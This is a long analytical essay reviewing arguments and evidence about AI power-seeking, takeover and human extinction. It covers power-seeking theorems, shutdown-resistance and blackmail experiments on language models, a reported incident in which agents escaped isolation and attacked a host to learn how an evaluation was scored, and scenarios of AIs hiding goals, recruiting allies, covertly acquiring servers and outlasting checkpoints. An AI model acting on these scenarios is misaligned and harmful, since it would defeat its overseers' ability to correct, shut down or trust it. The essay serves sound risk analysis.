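People are obstacles if they might switch the AI off, change its goals or otherwise stop its work. MIRI adds that people could also build a second superintelligent AI with different goals, which would be a more serious competitor than any human. This motive is strongest while people can still intervene, and it gives the AI a reason to take away their power but not always a reason to kill them. If the AI could protect itself from interference in some easier way, the motive would largely disappear.

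People also occupy land, breathe the air and need sunlight, water and food, all of which an AI could use for something else. The motive to take these resources doesn't depend on people being able to resist. It could grow as people become weaker, because an AI with better technology can use more of what they need. The harm may also be a side effect, as with the heat from Sable's factories. MIRI compares humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without thinking.

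Bostrom's two versions of a takeover match these motives. In one, the AI deliberately strikes people who might oppose it, and in the other, its worldwide construction takes the space people live in. An AI could have both motives, but they need different safeguards. An AI that willingly accepted being switched off would have less reason to treat its operators as a threat, but it might still use up what people need to live if nobody noticed in time to switch it off.

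Neither motive requires the AI to hate people or to be conscious. The chess program Stockfish captures its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win. Both motives are also conditional. In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants to calculate pi would cooperate with people as long as it expected cooperation to produce more digits, and would destroy them if it came to expect more digits that way. Whether an AI that had already secured control would spare the survivors depends on what else it values.

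### Ten possible futures

A toy case shows why an agent with no interest in survival might still avoid shutdown. Suppose an AI agent has ten possible futures. Shutdown leads to one of them, but if the agent stays on, it can choose among the other nine. Each future has a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to reach the highest-scoring one.

Suppose shutdown leads to one future, staying on leaves nine others open, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent then prefers staying on in 90% of cases. If staying on left 99 futures open, it would prefer staying on in 99% of cases. The agent has this preference even though nobody gave it a survival instinct, because its favourite future is usually one that it can reach only by staying on.

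The result depends on the agent looking ahead. If it cares only about the next moment, it compares two states, being shut down and being on but not yet in any of the nine futures. Each state has one random score, so the agent prefers to stay on only half the time.

To gain from keeping its options open, the agent must also be able to choose among them later. If chance picks one of the nine futures instead, the agent has to compare the score for shutdown with the average score of those nine. Either is equally likely to be higher, so the chance that the agent does better by avoiding shutdown is again 50%.

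### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind for a much larger class of cases. The proofs use Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in AI research. Each consists of a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

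They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and V\* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from *s* onwards. A reward *t* steps away counts γ*ᵗ* times as much as one now, where γ is between 0 and 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts the current reward because the agent can't affect it, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

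In the toy case, shutdown has a power of 0.5, because a single random score averages 0.5. Being on and able to choose has a power of 0.9, because the highest of nine random scores averages 0.9.

Turner and colleagues shuffle rewards to avoid assuming that the computer chooses scores evenly at random. If any ten different scores are assigned to the ten futures in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest score in exactly one tenth of the 3,628,800 orders. Their paper uses "most reward functions" to mean most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. The general theorems guarantee only that at least as many shuffles favour the option with more possibilities as favour the one with fewer, which is weaker than the 90% in this example.

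"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows that agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run tend not to end up in any particular state that lasts forever, provided that they could reach others. Shutdown is usually such a state in these models. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught at once by a ghost can reach only a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding an immediate death, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

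These theorems are about optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see exactly which state it is in. They also require one part of the environment to contain a copy of another. Real AI systems rarely behave optimally and never see everything. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over, but did not prove it.

They conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking policies would disempower anyone. Keeping options open can also mean avoiding damage. In another of their examples, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it tends to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because it can't undo the breakage.

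### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad criticizes the argument by distinguishing between finding power useful, pursuing it, and pursuing it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To establish that catastrophe would follow, the argument has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get what they want.

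An AI can be misaligned without endangering people. One that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry. Thorstad thinks the argument for danger requires an AI that gives far too little weight to harming humanity, or one that values some other goal so much that the harm hardly matters to it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. States want power, but they don't necessarily destroy every competitor, since they may place at least a modest value on the welfare of foreigners.

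Bank robbers and states are imperfect comparisons, because the restraint Thorstad describes comes from caring about people, and the two sides disagree about whether AI systems will. But he is right that supporters of the argument cannot simply assume that AI systems will be indifferent to people. They have to argue for it from how training works.

Thorstad's evidence on training comes partly from language models. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone on Earth tumours to run more medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer, and then proposed this plan. The model rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. With older systems, people had to write down the goal in a simple formula, which made disastrous misreadings easy. A model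 that has learned from a vast amount of human writing is much less likely to misunderstand what people mean.

MIRI responds that an AI can give the right answers in an ethics test without having human values. The exchange with GPT-4o is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but weak evidence about how a more powerful system would behave if it could carry out the plan. But if developers can use a system's understanding to shape what it does as well as what it says, Russell's example becomes a poor guide to how AI is likely to fail.

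### Trained goals are not random draws

The toy case and the theorems count possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. Suppose that, with probability *p*, training produces an agent that accepts shutdown when people ask for it, and otherwise produces one with random scores. The chance that the agent prefers to stay on is then 0.9 × (1 − *p*), which is 45% if training works half the time and 0.9% if it works 99% of the time. The chance depends almost entirely on *p*, and the theorems do not provide a value for it.

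Turner and colleagues write that, without other information, people should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. They acknowledge that people do have other information, because designers try to choose good rewards, but add that doing so may still be difficult.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with an old lady crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to avoid becoming one. Listing more crimes he could commit against her wouldn't make him more dangerous either, although each one would increase the number of ways to shuffle his values that would make him prefer a crime.

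He also asks what would happen if the single shutdown state became a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move around inside it forever, doing things like counting sheep, but can never leave. In the toy case, with 81 Dreamland states and nine other futures, an agent with random scores would choose Dreamland 90% of the time. If real agents behaved this way, people could remove the danger by offering them a Dreamland. But if real agents would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, we can infer little about their behavior from the number of states, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

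I think Dreamland is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting states. It is a weaker objection to the older argument from Omohundro and Bostrom, which never relied on counting. An AI that wants something in the outside world can't get it through activities that don't affect that world, however many such activities there are. But this leaves open how likely training is to produce such an AI.

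Thorstad also draws on *Instrumental Divergence* by Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher. Gallow considers an agent with random desires and finds that it would tend to prefer choices that keep later choices open. He doubts that this leads to catastrophe, because disempowering humanity might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He finds no similar general tendency for the agent to acquire resources or improve itself.

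This last result partly depends on which options are compared. If futures are scored at random, shutdown is as likely to beat any particular one of the nine others as to lose to it, but the agent stays on 90% of the time because it can choose the best of the nine. Similarly, any two complete plans may be equally likely to suit a random goal, even if most of the best plans begin by acquiring resources. Whether they do depends on the environment and on what the agent can later do with the resources, so it is hard to settle in general.

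Elstner, a forum commenter, accepts that the original theorems describe what happens when someone selects from a collection of agents, but points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that comes closer to describing particular trained agents. Even a theorem about trained agents would still need assumptions about training, and those are easier to test by watching what AI systems do.

### Do AI systems resist shutdown?

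Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested this in 2025. It gave AI models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't mention allowing the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes later experiments with more models, some of which interfered in as many as 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

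Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they may have resisted because it was unclear which instruction took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting.

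If they are right, the models did not seek survival for its own sake, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require that. It predicts that an AI will treat shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task, which is close to what the confused models did. Encouragingly, one clear sentence removed the problem, so the tendency was easy to override in those models. Palisade's results suggest that the same fix may not work equally well for every model.

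*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models would harm someone to protect themselves or their task. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

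The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, and they reported no known case of such behaviour in real use. The models may also have treated the situation as fiction. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This suggests that suspecting a test made the model behave better. If so, good behaviour in other tests is less reassuring than it looks.

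Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this type of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with studies from the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language, and complained that it relied too much on anecdotes, used too few control conditions and too readily described models in human terms. Their criticism is a good reason not to treat a blackmail rate as a measure of how often models would harm people in ordinary use, but a weaker reason to ignore an experiment that compares the same model under different instructions.

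The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a real event. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

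This incident resembles the pattern that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Information about how an evaluation is scored is useful for doing well in it, and the agents had to get past Hugging Face's security to reach something they could use. They did not need to be hostile to the company to break in. The incident is much weaker evidence for the catastrophic version of the argument, which Thorstad criticises, because the agents' aim appears to have been limited to a single evaluation. To endanger humanity in this way, an AI would need a goal that gave it reason to seek far more power, and the ability to get it.

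## How could an AI gain control without attacking anyone?

An AI could seek power through methods people use every day, such as giving good advice, winning supporters, earning money and building factories. These methods are mostly legal, and many people would welcome them. An AI could also combine several, for instance by spending its earnings on factories.

### Handing over decisions

Suppose a company uses an AI to suggest prices, and a manager approves each suggestion. The AI's prices turn out better than the manager's, so the manager begins to approve them without checking them. A competitor drops the approval step and can change its prices faster, so the company drops it too. If the same thing happens with loans, hiring, medical treatment and military planning, people may eventually lose the skills they would need to make these decisions themselves.

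In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe part of this process, although they are sceptical about AI takeover. They write that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer controls such as regular audits, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect businesses to adopt these because a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

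This is a good reason to expect companies to fix mistakes that cost them money, but a weaker reason to expect them to notice an AI that does excellent work while it waits for a chance to take control. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines this situation in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. His AIs mostly behave well, so people run more and more of them and let them operate robots and weapons. He compares them to a population that avoids hopeless local uprisings and waits until it has a real chance of winning a revolution.

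An AI can gain control without attacking anyone only if it makes better or cheaper decisions than people, it hides its harmful goals, and people become unable or unwilling to overrule it. If the AI has no harmful goals, people may still lose influence, but through slow displacement rather than takeover.

People could interrupt the process at almost any time before they lose the necessary skills. An organisation can keep staff who know how to do the work, make the AI's actions reversible and limit its permissions. But these precautions cost money, so an organisation whose competitors skip them may skip them too unless the law requires them of everyone.

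### Persuading people

An AI without formal authority could try to persuade the people who have it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and used six AI models from four companies.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that tried to increase their agreement, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, a larger increase than any group of humans achieved.

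| Human persuaders | Number | Increase in agreement over the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

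Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 when it could write freely. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

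In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

This is strong evidence that AI can beat experts in short text conversations with strangers who have agreed to take part. Winning political control is much harder, because people would have to make sacrifices over a long period while opponents argued back, perhaps with AI systems of their own. The AI's effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect on those attitudes,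 and neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment doesn't settle this. They had already criticised an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily, and the same objection applies here.

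An AI might gain supporters without asking anyone to act against their interests. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs recruit allies with money, as well as deception, threats and promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Someone who accepts a well-paid job from an AI may be acting sensibly, at least in the short run. An AI also wouldn't need to win over a whole electorate if it could convince the few people who decide whether to trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger of AI persuading the people who audit AI systems.

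An AI that relies on persuasion needs people in power to do what it wants, so they can stop it by refusing. Organisations can make refusal easier by requiring several people to approve sensitive decisions and limiting private contact between an AI and its auditors. Opponents can reply to a public campaign, but an AI that recruits people secretly may face no opposing argument.

### Copies, money and property

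Karnofsky's main argument is that AIs could gain control through their numbers, without being superintelligent. He assumes an AI about as capable as a person who works remotely. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first such system could immediately run an enormous number of copies.

His estimate adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations, which are a computer's basic steps of arithmetic, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing that trained the AI could run

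10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸

copies for a year, or roughly 300 million. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the same calculation would give about 30 million copies, which would still be a huge workforce. Karnofsky says Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher figure than his own.

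A huge workforce isn't automatically powerful, though. If 300 million copies all offered the same services, the price of those services would fall. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that the value of a task tends to drop once machines can do it. Copies of one system may also make the same mistakes. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate against people, but real agents may not all do so. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents did not join the attack.

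An AI would have to protect itself from shutdown to turn earnings into power. It might do paid work or trade on financial markets, then rent servers through a human ally who signs the contracts. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs aim for an "AI headquarters", a property that people officially own but where the AIs can safely run servers and later build factories. If they already worked for a large company, they might instead secretly use its servers while appearing to do their jobs.

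He also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs. A single AI might then break into enough servers to make its first copies, and after that its activities could look like those of an ordinary investment firm. This version begins with a cyberattack, which an AI could avoid only if it could pay for its computers or already had permission to use them.

The AI would have to earn more than its computing costs and keep control of the money without revealing that it was giving the orders. Banks and cloud companies could make this difficult by checking who their customers are and investigating businesses whose owners can't explain their decisions. People could also cut the power while most of the servers were in a few known places, but this would be much harder once the AI had many sites or a government that protected it.

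### Factories that build factories

An AI with money would still depend on people to generate its electricity, make its chips and repair its machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note written for the research organisation Forethought, explains how automated industry could end that dependence.

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras so that the AI can watch them work and give advice. They guess that this would double each worker's output, that better-run organisations would triple it, and that moving office workers into manual jobs would double the total again. Together, these changes would raise physical production about tenfold.

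In the second stage, robots replace all the workers. They run a network of factories that makes the parts and machines for more factories, so no single robot needs to be able to copy itself. The final stage uses extremely small machines, on the reasoning that smaller things can reproduce faster, as bacteria do compared with larger organisms.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the second stage in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, which produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so factories that only made more factories might double in about two years. Better management by AI could shorten that to a year or less. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night. It might do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories lengthens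 this to one or two years, and savings on human labour shorten it to about one. They give roughly a year in the main text, but conclude with "a few years" in the appendix.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds six years. The limit is ten years with five doublings at each speed, and two years with one.

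If robots never became cheaper, growth would be much slower. The world has produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them. Reaching that number would take about 30 doublings, or about 30 years at one doubling a year.

The researcher Damon Binder reached a similar starting figure, which he discussed with Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). He used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a self-replicating economy with free labour would double about once a year, even under heavy regulation. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The same is true of Davidson and Hadshar's estimates, which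 assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies.

The network would also have to be complete, because if robots could build everything except advanced chips, the AI would still need people. Davidson and Hadshar don't expect a shortage of raw materials to stop growth, but they acknowledge that one slowly improving type of machinery could hold back everything else.

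Factories are easy to see and need land and energy, so people would have many opportunities to limit them. A government could also require that people keep control of the power supply or one essential component. But it might be reluctant to impose such limits, because automated industry would provide cheap goods and military strength. Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A government that feared being outgrown by a rival would have a strong reason to keep building factories.

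### When people use AI to seize power

A human could also end up in control. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Coup leaders normally need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do those jobs, the leaders would no longer need these people's consent. The danger would be greatest if the AI were loyal to one person, perhaps secretly.

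A coup of this kind need not end in extinction, because its leaders want to stay alive and most of them would presumably want other people to rule over. Even a regime that killed everyone except its own members would leave some humans alive. The coup could still be an existential catastrophe if AI soldiers and police made the regime impossible to remove.

In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that such a coup would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the leaders would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. The commenter added that if an AI could take over a country and then handed power to the person who had asked for it, alignment would seem to be working. This would be good evidence of alignment if the AI expected no better chance to take power for itself,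 but a misaligned AI that was waiting for a better chance might also hand over power.

Developers could reduce the danger by training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and by letting outside auditors check them for secret loyalties. Armies could also keep enough human soldiers in essential roles that a leader would still need their cooperation.

### Does intelligence bring power?

In an article for CNA, Toby Walsh argues that the paperclip story "confuses intelligence with power". He cites the growing opposition to data centres as evidence that people can resist the spread of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor develop the same distinction in more detail, defining power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, mainly because they have better knowledge and tools.

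Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But people would lose control only if those capabilities gave AI systems a great deal of power and the systems used it against people. Alignment researchers try to make powerful systems safe, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from becoming so powerful.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the economic effects of AI to arrive slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread, because organisations had to find uses for them and change how they worked. This is a strong objection to scenarios where people hand over most decisions, or automate most factories, within a few years. It is weaker against an AI that earns money or recruits allies on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government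 Intervention?* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They are writing about people who misuse AI, but an AI acting for itself could avoid the same delays. Their 2025 essay also excludes military AI, which could give a system a lot of power directly.

The later essay recommends resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan want much better defences for hospitals, schools and power grids. These would help against an attack by a person or an AI, but less against an AI that people had let into these systems themselves.

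Walsh, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence does not automatically bring power. However, much of the resistance they rely on comes from people who can refuse, and an AI could use persuasion, money and convenience to get them to agree. Their objection is therefore strongest when an AI needs the agreement of many people who know what they are agreeing to.

### Would people have enough chances to intervene?

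Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that people would reach several checkpoints at which they could prevent a catastrophe. The simplest option would be not to build a superintelligent AI, or, as the psychologist Steven Pinker put it, "don't build one". People could also keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of a fully automated economy, deny it access to weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down when it became threatening.

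Blake Richards and his co-authors give another reason the AI might cooperate for a long time. They argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity while it depended on people for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. This is plausible, but that dependence would protect people only until automated industry could replace them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could use the later checkpoints once a superintelligence existed. It might make money on financial markets, hack into military networks and keep backups in many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banking that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. They think deciding not to build it is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree to hold back. They note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the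 Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. No serious incident had occurred by then, so this is weak evidence about what the companies would do after one.

Their reply too readily assumes that a superintelligence could accomplish what it plans. Even an excellent plan for acquiring chips and power stations takes time to carry out, and people can act in the meantime. They can also use the later checkpoints before superintelligence exists. For example, a government could limit AI control of weapons or electricity today.

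Another weakness of the checkpoints argument is that it depends on people wanting to intervene. When an AI gains power peacefully, each step may look like an improvement, such as better advice or cheaper goods. The checkpoints could also fail together, because a government that trusts its AI adviser about the economy may well trust it about weapons and about whether the adviser needs an off switch. Karnofsky expects people to see some warning signs, but he points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people often go from peace to fighting very quickly.

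### What happens when people object

Karnofsky doesn't expect a takeover to stay peaceful. By "defeat", he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In his scenario, the AIs use their headquarters to build military equipment, develop powerful weapons or take control of other people's machines.

Whether an AI would have to use force depends on what people could still do to stop it. If they controlled the army and the power supply, the AI would have to give way, deceive them for longer or fight. If it already ran the payment systems, farms and power stations, it could ignore protests or threaten to withdraw its services. Carrying out that threat could kill people even if the AI never attacked anyone. Karnofsky suggests that an AI headquarters could become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

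An AI could keep control without fighting if people depended on it or feared it enough. Control based on persuasion alone would be much less secure, because people can change their minds, and most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had disappeared within ten months.

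## Would an AI in control kill everyone?

If an AI takes over, by force or by persuasion, and people are still alive but can no longer stop it, an account of extinction has to explain why the AI would then kill them. Even researchers who agree that a takeover would be a disaster disagree about this step. Nate Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon, with anything like today's methods, would be "a death sentence". In a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

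### Three reasons to kill

An AI might kill people to remove resistance and stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Soares expects killing people to be easier than monitoring them all, especially if they try to evade it. Carl Shulman, another researcher on the long-term risks of AI, replied that an advanced AI society could spare several superintelligent guards for every human. If he is right, this motive is strong only while the AI is too weak to guard people easily.

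An AI might also use up what people need to live. Soares points out that plants and animals contain energy an AI could burn. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of living matter yields only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. The Sun could supply far more energy, but if an AI surrounded it with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. Christiano thinks it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate first.

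People could also die in the struggle for control. A fairly weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats. Several AIs might fight one another. Growing a few days faster would gain the AIs very little as a group, but it could decide a war between two of them, so each might strip the planet of the resources it needed. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep such wars short.

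A war could kill billions and still leave survivors whom the winner had no particular reason to hunt down. An AI that froze or overheated the planet, however, would kill everyone unless it made an effort to keep some people alive. Much of the debate is therefore about how much effort that would take and whether an AI would make it.

### What it would cost to spare people

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

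π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

with both distances in metres. An AI that captured all the Sun's light would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion by leaving a gap for the Earth.

For an AI that could travel to other stars, even this would be negligible, and sparing people would set it back mainly through delay. Because the universe is expanding, an AI that starts later can reach fewer galaxies. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow an AI down by more like a month than a year. He estimates that killing people would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources.

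A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano notes that people would spend far more than that on goals such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. With such a small share of resources at stake, even a very slight preference for human survival would outweigh what the AI could gain by killing everyone. By the same reasoning, a slight dislike of people could be enough to make the AI kill them.

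### A small price is still a price

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (September 2024), Yudkowsky argued that the size of the solar system would not keep humanity safe. He compared the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of about $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's output is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, but Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about people would have slightly less energy for its own purposes if it let sunlight reach the Earth, and would get nothing in return.

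Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. That is roughly 0.06% of his fortune, more than a million times the share that humanity would need. But Yudkowsky was describing only goals in which Arnault has no interest. He noted that even if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them. There are many more possible causes than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

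But an AI built by people has more connection to humanity than to a random cause. Christiano argues that there are many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it and that it has dealt with. Training seems to produce messy collections of preferences, and he knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that none of them would favour human survival. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care at least slightly, but not a chance as low as 10%.

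Soares answered that his post was only about why an AI would kill people if it were completely indifferent to them. He acknowledged that the case for expecting extinction also needs an argument that AI will be indifferent. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore works against anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system, but it doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent. Nobody has studied the kind of mind he and Christiano are discussing. That uncertainty favours Christiano, because he only needs to show that near certainty is unjustified.

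Yudkowsky also argues that one modest AI wouldn't protect the Earth, because companies would go on to build more ambitious ones. He cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, as evidence that training encourages persistence. When a bug stopped the target of a computer security test from starting, o1 found another way to start it and made it print the answer. This shows that o1 kept working on a task when it met an obstacle, but it is weak evidence that a later AI would try to capture all the Sun's light.

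### Caring in the wrong way

An AI could care about people and still treat them terribly. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Or it might scan everyone's brain and leave the digital copies in a simulated world, where the first copy to master the system could rule forever.

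Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expects it to replace people with a version it liked better, which he doesn't count as survival. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end wild animals' suffering.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, addresses this objection in a LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He asks what people would do if they found aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet. He doubts that people would do anything the aliens would consider as bad as death. Respecting what existing beings actually want seems to him a fairly natural form of kindness, and one that an AI might share.

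The list of wishes gone wrong shows that "caring about people" can mean many things, but it doesn't show how likely each meaning is. Thorstad's imagined crimes against the old lady have the same limitation. However, Greenblatt's example comes from human behaviour, and the two sides disagree about whether AI systems would resemble people in this respect.

### Would people be worth keeping?

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive if it could profit from trading with them. Economists argue from comparative advantage that even a much less productive partner has something to offer. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries, one of which makes everything faster than the other.

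| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
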